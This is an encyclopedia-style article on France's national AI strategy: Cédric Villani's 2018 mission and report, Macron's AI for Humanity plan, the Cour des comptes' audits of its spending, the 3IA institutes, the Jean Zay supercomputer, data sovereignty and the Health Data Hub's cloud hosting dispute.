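# Cédric Villani's 2018 AI mission and France's AI for Humanity strategy

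## The Villani mission, its report and Macron's AI for Humanity plan

AI for Humanity is France's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, which President Emmanuel Macron announced on 29 March 2018 at a conference of the same name in Paris. Macron promised €1.5 billion by 2022, mostly for research, along with more open data and a public debate on ethics. He drew on *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report that his prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had requested from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The report came out the same week as the speech. The state has since extended the strategy into second and third phases.

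### The mission

Villani won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2010, and directed the Institut Henri Poincaré, a mathematics institute in Paris, from 2009 to 2017. Voters in Essonne, south of Paris, elected him to the National Assembly in 2017 as a candidate of Macron's party. He sat outside the party from 2020 and left parliament in 2022. AI was not his field, and he admitted in the report's foreword that he had deeply underestimated it as a young mathematician in the 1990s. He also wrote there that he was later surprised to find AI researchers citing his work on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the least cost.

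France already had an AI plan when Philippe turned to Villani. Axelle Lemaire, digital minister under the previous president, François Hollande, had launched France IA, and Hollande received its report on 21 March 2017. Villani introduced that day's plenary session, according to the press kit *La stratégie IA en France* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2017). Hollande left office two months later. Six days before the France IA event, Parliament's technology office, where deputies and senators study scientific questions together, had published its own study, de Ganay and Gillot's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017). The CNIL, France's data protection authority, was working on the ethics of algorithms. Villani named all three efforts as starting points for his own work.

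The mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani told the technology office on 5 April 2018 that he had expected it to take four months (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). The subject proved more complicated, and he used the extra two months to prepare the national strategy with the government. Ministers had therefore been working on the same files as his team for weeks before Macron gave his speech.

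Six people worked with Villani on the mission. Marc Schoenauer, the mission's AI researcher, was a principal senior researcher at Inria, the national research institute for computer science. He had spent twenty years in the applied mathematics laboratory of the École Polytechnique with the CNRS, France's main public research organisation, before moving to Inria in 2001. In 2003 he and Michèle Sebag founded TAO, an Inria team on machine learning and optimisation. He had supervised 35 doctorates and been president of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence from 2002 to 2004. Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer, ran digital and AI projects at the defence procurement agency.

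The other four came from the French Digital Council, a body that advises the government. Yann Bonnet was its general secretary and had steered the national consultation that led to the 2016 Law for a Digital Republic. Charly Berthet, a lawyer, headed the council's legal and institutional affairs, and François Levin headed its economic and social affairs. Anne-Charlotte Cornut was its rapporteur.

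The team heard 450 people in France and abroad, and another 1,600 took part in a public consultation, according to *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019), an account of the conference written for its host, the Collège de France. The non-profit Parlement & Citoyens built the consultation website. Villani and his colleagues also travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, London, Berlin, Tel Aviv, Haifa and several other cities. Two science fiction authors let them print short stories in the report.

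Olivier Ezratty, a technology consultant, described the hearings less warmly in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a long post on his blog, Opinions Libres. Five to twenty guests shared a session of about two hours, and each had five or ten minutes to speak. Ezratty wrote that Villani took careful notes and asked good questions, but that the format encouraged guests to argue for their own profession's interests. Researchers asked for research funding, lawyers asked for new laws, and few guests offered an overall view. He thought researchers had fared best, which did not surprise him because two of them were on the mission, while some entrepreneurs found none of their proposals in the report.

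### What the team proposed

Villani told the Assemblée nationale hearing that *sens* in the French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, meant a direction for public policy, a significance for developments that could look obscure, and an explanation for people outside the field. He offered no definition of AI. His own had kept changing during the six months, until he concluded that nobody could give a clear one and that it was better not to try.

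The report has six parts. The longest covers economic policy and data, and begins with the United States and China, whose spending Europe could not match. Villani argued that France and Europe could find a place in AI without a "European Google", but that they needed to open up data that a few large companies kept to themselves and choose which industries to focus on.

Four sectors met the team's criteria: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. In each, AI could bring major changes for the economy and the public, capable companies and public bodies already existed, and data or expertise was available. Each also needed the state to make the first move. Banking and insurance did not meet this last criterion, although France is strong in both, because private firms were already investing and did not want the state involved.

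The team wanted each sector to work on a few large problems, such as detecting diseases early or running city transport without emissions. It suggested that a committee from government, the professions, industry and public research could choose each sector's problems and let companies and laboratories choose the techniques. The team took this method from DARPA, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. DARPA's programme directors are experts on short appointments who pay several groups to work on the same problem and can stop a project at once. The team wrote that a 10% success rate should frighten nobody, but conceded that French officials must spend public money on specific needs with guaranteed results. Companies would also get "sandboxes", in which regulators relax certain rules for a time, help firms comply with the others and provide resources for field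 trials.

The team also proposed changes to public purchasing, on which the French state and local authorities spend close to €70 billion a year. It thought too little of that money went to anything new. Officials who tested a product successfully often had to reopen competition before they could buy it, and they were personally responsible for the contracts they signed, so they kept to familiar procedures. The team recommended contracts that run from research to purchase without a second tender, and legal protection for buyers who take a reasonable risk. A coordinator working across the ministries would carry out the strategy with a centre of about thirty specialists.

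Villani's team worried that public research institutions were losing both senior researchers and new graduates to Facebook and Google, which were enlarging or opening laboratories in Paris. These losses also hurt teaching, since the same researchers train the next generation, and master's courses in AI were already turning good students away. The team looked to Canada, which had committed 125 million Canadian dollars to AI, mainly around institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. It proposed four to six interdisciplinary institutes across France, the 3IA institutes, with far less paperwork than a university and large salary supplements. It also called for a supercomputer for AI research, access to a European commercial cloud, and at least double the pay for public researchers at the start of their careers. The team granted that matching the American companies' pay was unrealistic, but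 said the gap had grown so wide that it put off even graduates who wanted to work for the public good.

The third part of the report covers work and employment. Villani called it the vaguest part, because economists who start from different assumptions reach different conclusions about jobs. Given this uncertainty, the report proposed a permanent public laboratory that would forecast changes in work and test responses with particular groups of employees. France was spending €32 billion a year on vocational training and mostly left employees to manage their own training. The team doubted that this suited people in jobs at high risk of automation, who might need a programme designed for them.

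The report also described a flaw in how France funds training. Companies pay in proportion to their payroll, so a small firm that writes software for driverless cars can take over much of the value in an industry and contribute almost nothing to retraining the workers it displaces elsewhere. As a remedy, the report proposed only negotiations along the whole chain of production, perhaps under the International Labour Organization. It set a much firmer target for AI education, which was to triple the number of people France trained in AI within three years, at every level from two-year diplomas to doctorates, including joint degrees in subjects such as law and AI.

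The fourth part, on ecology, opens with a warning that global demand for data storage could exceed silicon production by 2040. The team wanted AI to help with energy, farming and climate research, but also to use less energy itself. It backed research on neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain and can use far less power. It also proposed a certificate for the most efficient cloud providers and a public website with a simple calculator for comparing the environmental footprint of digital products. The state would open its data on weather, farming, transport, energy and biodiversity by 2019.

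The report's fifth part covers ethics, including a plan for an independent national committee, and its final part covers inclusion. The team set a goal for women to make up 40% of students in digital subjects at universities, business schools and their preparatory classes by 2020. They argued that this was fairer and that a narrow group of designers is more likely to build its own unnoticed biases into a system. They also proposed a national database to record inequality between men and women in technology companies, and a fund to support diversity in AI.

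The same part covers people who struggle with official procedures. An AI system could help them describe their situation in the terms an office uses and complete routine steps for them. They would have the right to know whether they were dealing with a civil servant or a machine, and to ask for a human if something went wrong.

At the Assemblée nationale hearing, the deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel asked Villani how France would reach 40% in two years. He called the goal ambitious but said that without one the effort would fade. He proposed advertising, information and above all mentoring, which he thought worked better than broad appeals to culture. But he also told her that the share of women entering the École normale supérieure, one of the most selective colleges in France, was no higher than 25 years earlier and probably lower. Such soft measures were unlikely to reverse this trend by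 2020.

Battistel asked what the proposals would cost. Villani replied that the team had done many calculations but deliberately left them out, because the sums for research, industry, training and transport differ so much in scale that a total would have obscured more than it clarified. This was a fair technical point, but it meant that the report gave no cost estimate against which to measure the government's later offer, and no order in which to fund the proposals.

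### Macron's speech and the plan

Yann LeCun of Facebook, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI were among the day's speakers at the Collège de France, and Macron spoke last. He had given his reasons in an interview with *Wired*, which Axios summarised in *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018). He said AI was a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China and could endanger democracy. He expected citizens to demand an explanation of the software that affected them, and imagined them saying, "I want to understand what is behind this algorithm".

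Cassard reports four lines of action from the speech:

- strengthen the French AI community, and its talent above all, through a network for research and experiment;
- open up data, so that French AI companies could emerge and grow;
- use French and European public money to speed up progress in certain sectors, from health to mobility;
- set the terms of a political and ethical debate from which shared rules could come.

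Macron promised more than €1.5 billion for this over his five-year term. Nearly €400 million of it would go to calls for projects and to challenges in "disruptive" innovation, through a state innovation fund. Villani told parliament that the government had roughly "doubled the stake" of France IA, which had called for €1.5 billion over some ten years. He added that the sum covered research, defence and part of the development work in certain sectors, and that money for training might follow. In Opinions Libres, Ezratty suspected that the €1.5 billion would come out of a €10 billion innovation plan that the government had already announced, which would give AI a larger share of existing money but little new money.

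Accounts of the plan also differ over private money. *Strategy on artificial intelligence*, from Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, describes the government as spending "€1.5 billion over five years and €500 million in private funding". The wording is unclear, since a government cannot spend private funding, but it most naturally means that the €500 million was additional. Cassard gives a single investment figure without separating public from private money. The best evidence is a later description by the Ministère de l'Économie (2021) of the first plan as €1.5 billion of public funds, which means that sum cannot include €500 million from companies.

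Macron adopted the proposal for AI institutes almost unchanged. Villani's team had asked for four to six, and Macron announced four or five, attached to universities, within a national programme coordinated by Inria. Villani said his team had only hinted at Inria for that role, and the government made it explicit. The team had also wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years. Macron promised to double higher education's capacity to teach AI, which is clearly a lower goal, although the two do not measure quite the same thing. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that researchers would get access to cloud computing capacity.

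The measures that Cassard and Campus France list do not include doubled salaries. Ezratty wrote within days of the report's release that the idea had already met resistance because the government was afraid of opening Pandora's box. A physicist or historian on the same public pay scale could have asked for the same rise. Macron's measures left the scale unchanged. He announced individual chairs to attract leading researchers, modelled on Make Our Planet Great Again, his scheme for bringing climate scientists to France. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche also listed easier movement between public and private posts. Chairs suit researchers with international reputations, but Villani's team had been thinking of people with new doctorates and offers from Google.

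The four lines omit employment, ecology and inclusion, the subjects of three of the report's six parts. On employment, Villani could point only to talks that had begun with the labour minister. Macron added one proposal of his own, an international expert panel on AI similar to the UN's climate panel.

### Objections at the time

Ezratty's main complaint was that the team had a research policy and an ethical outlook but no industrial policy. By his count, 113 of its 135 proposals concerned the use of AI in France or the French market. He argued that no digital company becomes a world leader from a market that small, and that the team had little to offer a start-up that wanted to sell in the United States or Asia. He found no mention of Valeo or Navya, two French companies working on driverless vehicles, in the transport chapter. Where the team discussed new kinds of chip, its concrete proposal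 was a supercomputer for researchers, which would probably run on American processors and be out of date on the day it opened.

Some of Ezratty's criticism is too harsh. A report to a prime minister will naturally consist mostly of things a prime minister can do, and Villani insisted to parliament that France could not keep its rank without the rest of Europe. Ezratty also mistook the subjects of five supplementary chapters (education, health, agriculture, transport and defence) for the priority sectors. The report named four sectors for state action, including the environment. But the gap he saw in exports and chips was real.

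At the conference, Antoine Petit, head of the CNRS, warned France not to specialise in ethics while the Chinese and the Americans specialised in business. According to Ezratty, the audience applauded loudly. He shared the fear that France would end up with neither the ethics nor the business, because if foreign companies supplied the products, they would also bring their own view of ethics.

Battistel also remarked in parliament that the team had said much about data and rather little about software. Villani answered that researchers around the world share their algorithms, so most of the added value comes from using data and running experiments. He recalled a medical study, presented to the mission, in which the quality of the database had affected the results much more than the choice of algorithm. Ezratty doubted that data would do so much to build an industry. He wrote that a dataset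 is far from being a product, and that the more open the data, the less advantage it gives any one company. Villani wanted openness to give hospitals, small firms and public laboratories material that only the largest companies could then collect, so his case did not depend on one company gaining an advantage. He did assume, however, that French companies would be the ones to turn the data into products.

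A member of the public asked through the hearing's website whether it was contradictory to seek leadership in AI while helping foreign giants settle in France. Samsung, Fujitsu, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had all announced plans for AI research offices in the country on the day of Macron's speech. Villani saw no contradiction. He said the companies came because France had good researchers, and a protectionist policy would waste that interest. He wanted to make French research a better employer, and had warned earlier in the hearing that these laboratories would otherwise draw French researchers away. The government had passed over the salary proposal, which addressed that danger most directly.

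Claude de Ganay, the deputy who had co-written the technology office's 2017 study, asked that parliament monitor what followed, especially the money, and Villani agreed.

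## Where the €1.5 billion went: research, computing and training

Between 2018 and 2022 the French state committed, or bound itself to pay, about €1.27 billion for the AI strategy. This was some €255 million less than it had planned to spend, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the national audit court, the Cour des comptes. The court had already examined the strategy's research and higher education parts in April 2023. *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice of that first audit from SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre, gives the same planned total of €1,527 million.

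| Part of the strategy, 2018–2022 | Programmed (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 | +32% |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | −11% |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 | +32% |
| Economy | 390 | 114 | −71% |
| Higher education below the doctorate | 128 | 0 | −100% |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 | −17% |

Research accounted for 29% of the programmed money and 46% of the committed money. Commitments for the economy and higher education, the two parts meant to take AI beyond the laboratory, fell a combined €404 million short of the programmed amounts. The state programmed €390 million for the economy, close to the "nearly €400 million" that Macron had promised for calls for projects and disruptive innovation, but committed less than a third of it.

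Villani's proposals account for less of the rise in research spending than the table suggests. The Carnot institutes and the technological research institutes, two networks of laboratories that work with companies, spent about €160 million on joint research, four times the 2018 forecast. If the auditors counted all of this spending under research, the excess over the forecast makes up around €120 million of the €143 million increase.

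### Why the totals differ

The government wanted to announce the plan and start it quickly, so it moved money within ministries and drew on existing investment funds. Most of the €1.5 billion was therefore not new money, though it may have been new to AI. Ezratty had suspected this in 2018, and the audit supports that view. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing in the 2018–19 session instead called the €1.5 billion an additional effort, and compared it with the $13.5 billion that China's government was reportedly investing over three years.

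Paying for the plan this way also made the spending hard to track. A fund for innovation or for modernising public services pays for many things, and officials have to decide which of them count as AI. The auditors attribute the largest gaps between their figures and the government's to this difficulty. The government's total for the first phase is €1.85 billion, almost €580 million above theirs, and counting more of the general funds' spending as AI would produce such a difference.

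No department had kept a full record of what the state programmed, committed and spent, and officials had great trouble reconstructing consistent figures when the auditors asked for them. Private funding was even less well documented. The announced amounts kept changing and were not based on a rigorous method, and the auditors could not establish a reliable figure. Nobody has therefore confirmed the €500 million from companies that accompanied the 2018 announcement.

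### The 3IA institutes

An international jury selected four 3IA institutes in April 2019. Together they had 150 research chairs: 48 at PRAIRIE in Paris, 47 at 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice, 31 at MIAI in Grenoble and 24 at ANITI in Toulouse. The state also set up 43 chairs outside the institutes in 2020 and paid for about 300 doctoral contracts.

Inria estimates that in four years the institutes and their partners, mostly companies, brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. These numbers are large for a new network, but they come from the research programme's own coordinator and don't show how many of these people would have worked on AI anyway. Only 8% of the chairs, about a dozen, were international, so the institutes seem mainly to have organised and supported researchers already in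 France.

In its 2023 audit, the Cour des comptes found that French institutions had not previously treated AI as a discipline of its own, and that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind. But the auditors criticised how the state chose and funded the AI institutes. The jury gave more weight to the written proposals than to the strength of the universities behind them, and it left out Paris-Saclay, a major centre of French science. The institutes signed their agreements in the summer of 2020 and only really started in 2021, when some of their research plans risked being out of date.

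The 3IA institutes received four years of funding. The auditors thought this too short, and comparable German centres are funded for longer. In a question to the research minister, *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, the deputy Philippe Pradal raised the future of the Nice institute, whose funding after December 2023 was still unsettled. The state provided bridging money but committed the first funds for the successor programme only in November 2024.

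### Jean Zay

Within about a year of the report, researchers had the supercomputer it proposed. Jean Zay, which the CNRS runs on the Paris-Saclay campus, opened in 2019 with a speed of 16 petaflop/s (16 million billion calculations a second). Summit, in the United States, had 200, and even Switzerland's Piz Daint had 25. Three extensions brought Jean Zay to 37 petaflop/s in June 2022, less than a fifth of Summit's original speed.

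Ezratty's prediction that Jean Zay would be obsolete immediately was close to right in terms of raw power. But even after each extension, researchers asked for more computing time than it could offer, so it met a need. Access is free for open research, which makes up the great majority of its use, and inexpensive for other work. The CNRS also had engineers at Jean Zay and in four regional centres to help academic and industrial users. According to the auditors, this combination later inspired the European Commission's AI Factories, which offer computing and technical support together.

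The auditors use BigScience, an open research project, to show where the first phase fell short. Its researchers built Bloom, a language model that performed about as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same period. The auditors say nobody turned Bloom into a product like ChatGPT because the project lacked strong management that could have brought in a group of companies and enough money. Ezratty's complaint about the missing industrial policy fits Bloom better than it fits Jean Zay.

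### Pay, training and jobs

The strategy did not implement the proposal to at least double starting pay for public researchers. The research money paid for chairs, doctoral contracts, institutes and computing, none of which changes the public pay scale. Choose France, a separate scheme to attract AI researchers from abroad, fell short of its aims, and some of those involved blamed low salaries and the lack of help with moving.

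In March 2024 a government commission on AI proposed an "artificial intelligence exception" that would let public research institutions pay AI scientists more than their colleagues, as Research Professional News reported in *Government committee recommends rewriting civil service rules for AI specialists*. According to the French government's English summary of the commission's report, the exception would also free researchers from administrative constraints. Villani's team had asked for both changes six years earlier, but objections to treating AI differently from fields such as physics or history had stopped its proposal. The commission openly asked the state to make that distinction. The exception was one of 25 recommendations that together would cost an estimated €27 billion over five years. In late 2025 the auditors still described private-sector pay as a serious obstacle to academic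 careers in AI.

Training fell even further short of its plan. Macron had promised to expand it, but the state committed none of the €128 million it had planned to spend on courses below doctoral level. The 3IA institutes did some teaching, though it was not their priority. In October 2021 the prime minister announced the launch of a €77 million research programme on digital technology and education, but the state cancelled it after more than two years of preparation.

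The later phases have partly repaired this for specialists. Nine university centres now funded by the state had 39,200 people in AI courses in 2023 and aim for 101,600 a year by 2030. Enrolment would grow about 2.6 times in seven years, slower than the tripling in three years that Villani's team had in mind, although the two targets cover different groups of students. The auditors found very little for everyone else. Doctors, lawyers and accountants will need to know how AI changes their work, but courses that combine AI with another subject remain rare. In 2023 the auditors asked the research ministry to forecast how many AI-trained teachers and researchers the country would need, but by 2025 it had not done so.

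The report proposed a public laboratory on jobs. LaborIA, which the labour ministry and Inria created to study how AI affects work, skills and relations between employers and staff, partly matches that proposal. The strategy does not fund LaborIA, and the auditors want it to do more. They also recommend that the state bear part of the risk workers face when AI changes their occupation. The report similarly argued that people in the most exposed jobs should not have to manage their retraining alone.

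### Companies, ministries and the army

Most of the small sum for the economy went to two kinds of competition resembling the DARPA model in the Villani report. The first was a pair of "grand challenges". One, on medical diagnosis, funded 17 projects with mixed results, and its main project spent very little of its money. The other, on making AI systems safe and reliable enough for critical uses, produced more than a hundred software components for industry. Both lost momentum when their leaders left, and monitoring of money and results suffered too. DARPA's directors also leave after a few years, but the French challenges apparently had no organisation that could carry on the work.

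About a dozen smaller "AI Challenges" matched AI developers with ten companies and seven public bodies in the four sectors that Villani's team had chosen. The sponsors went on to use the technology in roughly one case in ten. Villani's team had been prepared for that success rate, but the economy ministry evaluated the programme and rightly judged it ineffective. The team had accepted that ambitious research would often fail, whereas these projects failed because nobody had rigorously tested whether the systems were robust enough for the sponsor's purpose.

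The money supported 46 projects in public administration through one call for proposals, including tools to reduce errors in traffic fines and to spot companies in difficulty. The auditors found the projects interesting but isolated. About €80 million more went to the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data. The state made very little use of public purchasing to bring AI into its own services, despite the Villani report's detailed proposals.

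Defence received over a quarter of the committed money, but the armed forces ministry managed it separately, with little involvement from the national coordinator. In 2023, the main defence project, ARTEMIS.IA, gave military intelligence a first working platform for processing large amounts of data.

### Who ran the strategy

The report had proposed about thirty specialists, but France got a coordinator with, in effect, one deputy. The first coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, served from February 2018 to November 2019 in a digital department under the prime minister. The government moved the post to the economy ministry in March 2020 to give more weight to industry and to the use of AI in companies. The economy part of the first phase still lost a larger share of its money than any other part except higher education.

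The coordinator had to work with more than twenty other bodies. Inria coordinated research from June 2019, the armed forces ministry ran the defence work, and the digital department remained responsible for public administration. The National Research Agency and Bpifrance, the public investment bank, distributed much of the money. Nine ministries were represented on the steering committee. The auditors found that some of these bodies had no clearly defined role.

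Supervision weakened over time. Officials gradually stopped collecting the indicators that measured progress and did not replace them. When the government announced a second phase in November 2021, it had not assessed the first as a whole. It adopted new indicators only in 2024, after the auditors had asked for them. By 2025 the auditors wanted a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with its own budget and authority over the other bodies. This would go well beyond what Villani's team had proposed.

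The auditors also checked what had happened to each of the Villani report's recommendations. About a third were still largely to be done in 2025, especially those on training and the wider use of AI. This count probably makes the strategy look more successful than it was, because it relies partly on the national coordinator's own information and the auditors counted a recommendation as done once the state had mostly carried it out, whether or not it worked.

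### The second and third phases

The government first presented the second phase as a €1.5 billion public effort to bring AI into the economy, but later programmed €1.055 billion for 2023–2025, about 30% less. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. The auditors put the rate of use at 35%, which is the share of committed money that had been paid out. Payments amounted to only 27% of the programmed sum.

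Delay explains much of this. The government announced the largest programme, nine university centres known as IA Clusters, in November 2021 but did not commit the money until three years later. By then it had cut the budget from €450 million to €360 million and the duration from seven years to five. All four 3IA institutes became IA Clusters, and Paris-Saclay now has one too. The grants mostly pay for temporary staff, which leaves universities without the permanent teachers they need. A €40 million scheme to fund chairs, on condition that universities create permanent posts, was delayed until the third phase.

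Nearly two-thirds of the second phase's money again went to research and higher education. Only €10 million, or 1%, went directly to helping companies adopt AI, and public administration received nothing. The €10 million paid for advice to small and medium-sized firms, about 700 of which took a first assessment.

The arrival of ChatGPT disrupted the plan. As late as 2021, French officials and scientists had not treated generative AI as a priority. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* records new measures in 2023 to build up French generative AI companies. They included €40 million for the Jean Zay supercomputer, which more than tripled its capacity to 126 petaflop/s. Demand was still more than five times what it could supply.

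The third phase began in February 2025, around the international AI summit in Paris. Its priorities are computing, talent, wider use and trustworthy AI. In July 2025 the government added a plan for companies, Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI"), which aims for every large French company, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of the very smallest to use AI by 2030. It also aims to train 15 million working people. The auditors noted that the government had announced far less public money for this phase than for the first two. Private investors promised €109 billion around the summit, but mostly for data centres, which do little by themselves to train a workforce.

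The third phase is still under way in late 2026. The National Research Agency planned to measure the first results of the IA Clusters this year, when France was also due to finish building Alice Recoque, a far more powerful successor to Jean Zay.

### How much of France's position comes from the plan

In *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the government's Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle credited the work since 2018 with making France a champion of AI, and cited the country's third place in a world ranking for 2023. The Cour des comptes reports the same third place, up from fifth in 2021, for research, training and infrastructure. Most of the public money went to these areas, so the government's claim is plausible there. The auditors also count more than 4,000 AI researchers in France, the third-highest number in the world.

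Other rankings are weaker evidence of the plan's effects. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, but a policy that began seven years earlier is unlikely to explain such a sudden rise. Private investment or the way the index is built could account for much of it.

France also started from a strong position, since its researchers were already attracting foreign laboratories in 2018, before the state had spent anything. The CNRS, Inria and the atomic energy commission then expanded their own AI work well beyond what the strategy paid for. The state has not attempted a comparison that accounts for these factors, and without one nobody can say how far France would have come without the strategy.

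The case for crediting the strategy is weakest for companies. France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and it came first in Europe for generative AI in several rankings. But French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024 alone, while the state committed €114 million to the economy in the whole first phase. The strategy seems to have given them mostly contacts. The national coordinator met many generative AI founders before they had created their companies or decided to build them in France, and many of the people the auditors interviewed considered this kind of network among the strategy's most useful results.

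## Data and European sovereignty

Villani's team built its economic policy on data because machine learning had changed how people write software. A machine learning system works out rules from examples instead of relying on programmers to write them, so a company with more and better examples has an advantage. In 2018 a handful of American and Chinese companies held most of this data. Villani cited a study in which the big American platforms received almost 80% of a month's visits to the 25 most popular websites in France. Russia and China kept most of their own users' data because, he argued, their governments had deliberately built up national companies. He wrote that France and Europe needed a data policy too, or they would become "digital colonies" of the Chinese and American giants.

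Villani thought the platforms had already won the contest for the personal data that people produce when they search, shop or talk to friends, but that nobody yet dominated the data of particular sectors, such as health and transport, where France had large datasets and established industries. His main example was the driverless car. A manufacturer has to record driving in all weathers, and what it learns in Paris is of little use in Mumbai, so even the American leaders were far from an acceptable level of safety. He argued that manufacturers would reach that level sooner if they pooled their records. The example has aged badly, since Google's sister company Waymo went on to run driverless taxis in several American cities without any such pool.

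### The remedies

In a 2017 EU-funded study, about 90% of businesses said they shared no data with other businesses. Villani's team wanted the state to encourage data commons, which a community shares and governs. One model was La Fabrique des Mobilités, a European transport programme whose members must contribute data before they can use anyone else's. The state would act as a trusted third party, supply standard contracts and set up a platform with data, software and computing power in each priority sector.

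The team proposed requiring some companies to open their data. French law already required this of firms running public services under concession and of gas and electricity networks. The team rejected a general rule for all "data of public interest" because an official report of 2015 had found no definition that would work in every sector, and because the internet giants might benefit most. It preferred to decide case by case, and sometimes to give access only to public bodies. It suggested readings from smart electricity meters and footage from motorway cameras as candidates.

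Data portability would let citizens control some of the data sharing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, lets people retrieve the personal data they have given to a company. Villani imagined patients passing theirs to a research institute, or a mayor appealing to residents to donate records from their travel apps. This required no new law, but a great many people would have to make the effort.

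Public purchasing was the most direct remedy but the hardest to use. European rules generally stop a public buyer from preferring a European supplier, while the United States has its Buy American Act. Villani wanted Europe to change the rules for markets in which foreign companies had an unfair lead. Until then, he thought France could make more use of existing exceptions, including one for the vital interests of the state, which might cover, for example, a repository of citizens' health data.

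Villani's rejection of a "European Google" follows from his view that the contest for personal data was already lost. A European search engine would have had to compete for that data in markets where the leader tends to take everything. His team also noted that the United States, China, Israel, Canada and Britain had each developed AI differently, so Europe had no single model to copy. France's own recent attempt to build a "sovereign cloud" had failed. The state launched the €150 million project in 2011, and it produced two companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither met its technical or financial goals, and the state had lost €38 million by the time it sold its shares in January 2017, according to the Cour des comptes' *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025).

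### Does strict data protection help European firms?

Villani believed that the GDPR could help European companies compete with the American technology giants. The regulation applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Had it existed twenty years earlier, he argued, Facebook, Amazon and Google would have found Europe harder to enter, and European rivals would have had time to grow. That may be right about the 1990s, but by 2018 start-ups could not afford the lawyers that the giants could easily pay for. Villani's team partly conceded this, warning that such fines were a serious risk for firms with untested business models. It wanted regulators to answer these firms' questions within three months.

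Later events give little support to the idea that privacy law is a commercial advantage. Hela Ghariani, who became director of the Health Data Hub in April 2026, told a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that non-European technology giants were "cannibalising" personal data despite the GDPR (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026)). The European Commission now wants to loosen the law. Under its "digital omnibus" proposal, data could stop counting as personal once it passes to another organisation. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, said that one aim was to give AI developers more training data (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 6* (2026)).

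Rules about who owns a supplier have protected European firms more than privacy rules have. The national cybersecurity agency awards its SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that meet its security requirements. Since 2022, a provider has needed a head office in the EU to qualify, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24% of the company individually or 39% together. A subsidiary of an American company cannot qualify, even if all its servers are in France. The state requires its most sensitive data to be held on SecNumCloud services or its own internal clouds. But qualifying is slow and expensive, and only nine companies had done so by July 2025. The Cour des comptes judged that the state's cloud policy had a real but modest effect on the French industry.

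### Data against chips and capital

Villani's team wrote that Europe was "neither sovereign nor autonomous" in making computer components, and asked how much autonomy was worth in an industry where Europe could hardly catch up. It recommended backing new designs, such as the brain-like chips in its ecology chapter, instead of trying to match Asian manufacturers. It also proposed a European cloud, and named OVH as the only European company that seemed able to compete internationally. It said little about capital beyond calling for more venture funding.

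The team's main mistake was to underestimate how much computing power AI would need. It described jobs that need thousands of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, as "quite rare", and thought dozens would be enough for most purposes, which was a fair judgment in 2018. Since then, companies have used many thousands of processors to train general-purpose language models, largely on text from the public internet, with little use of hospital or transport records. Processors, and the money to buy them, became the scarce resource, and the long queue for Jean Zay shows how scarce they were in France.

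A speaker at another of the inquiry's hearings defended something closer to Villani's view (Assemblée nationale). The speaker described the pursuit of one or two gigantic AIs as a kind of ideological domination, and said that China, India and many European researchers saw a different future for the technology. Smaller, specialised systems need good data from their sector, but many of them also start from a general model that someone else has paid to train, and American companies with enormous data centres still lead in those models. Data was a sound basis for a policy on health or transport, but too narrow a basis for catching up with the United States.

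### The Health Data Hub

France came closest to building the kind of platform the team had in mind with its health data hub, which Macron announced in 2018 and a law of 24 July 2019 created. The hub gives approved projects secure workspaces for analysing health records, including reimbursement data from the national health insurance system. Laurent Vilbœuf, its interim director until April 2026, traced its origin to a 2019 report on AI and health data by Villani and the senator Gérard Longuet. Macron had announced the hub before that report appeared, though the report may have influenced the law.

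The study used to choose a host ended in February 2019, before the law passed. It compared security, functions, performance, cost and delay, according to a Health Data Hub presentation (2024). Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, got the work without a competitive tender. This was close to the opposite of what Villani had recommended a year earlier. He had said that a health data repository might justify a preference for French or European suppliers, and had cited an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry as a sign of dependence.

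Opponents objected to both the procedure and the supplier. In March 2021 Anticor, an anti-corruption association, filed a complaint with the financial prosecutor alleging favouritism, according to a deputy's written question to the government (Assemblée nationale). The objection to the supplier concerned the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law under which US authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Because of this law, the CNIL would not approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. The council of the national health insurance fund also refused in 2021 to hand over a copy (Assemblée nationale). Without one, the Hub's staff had to ask the fund to extract the data for each project, and researchers had to wait for it.

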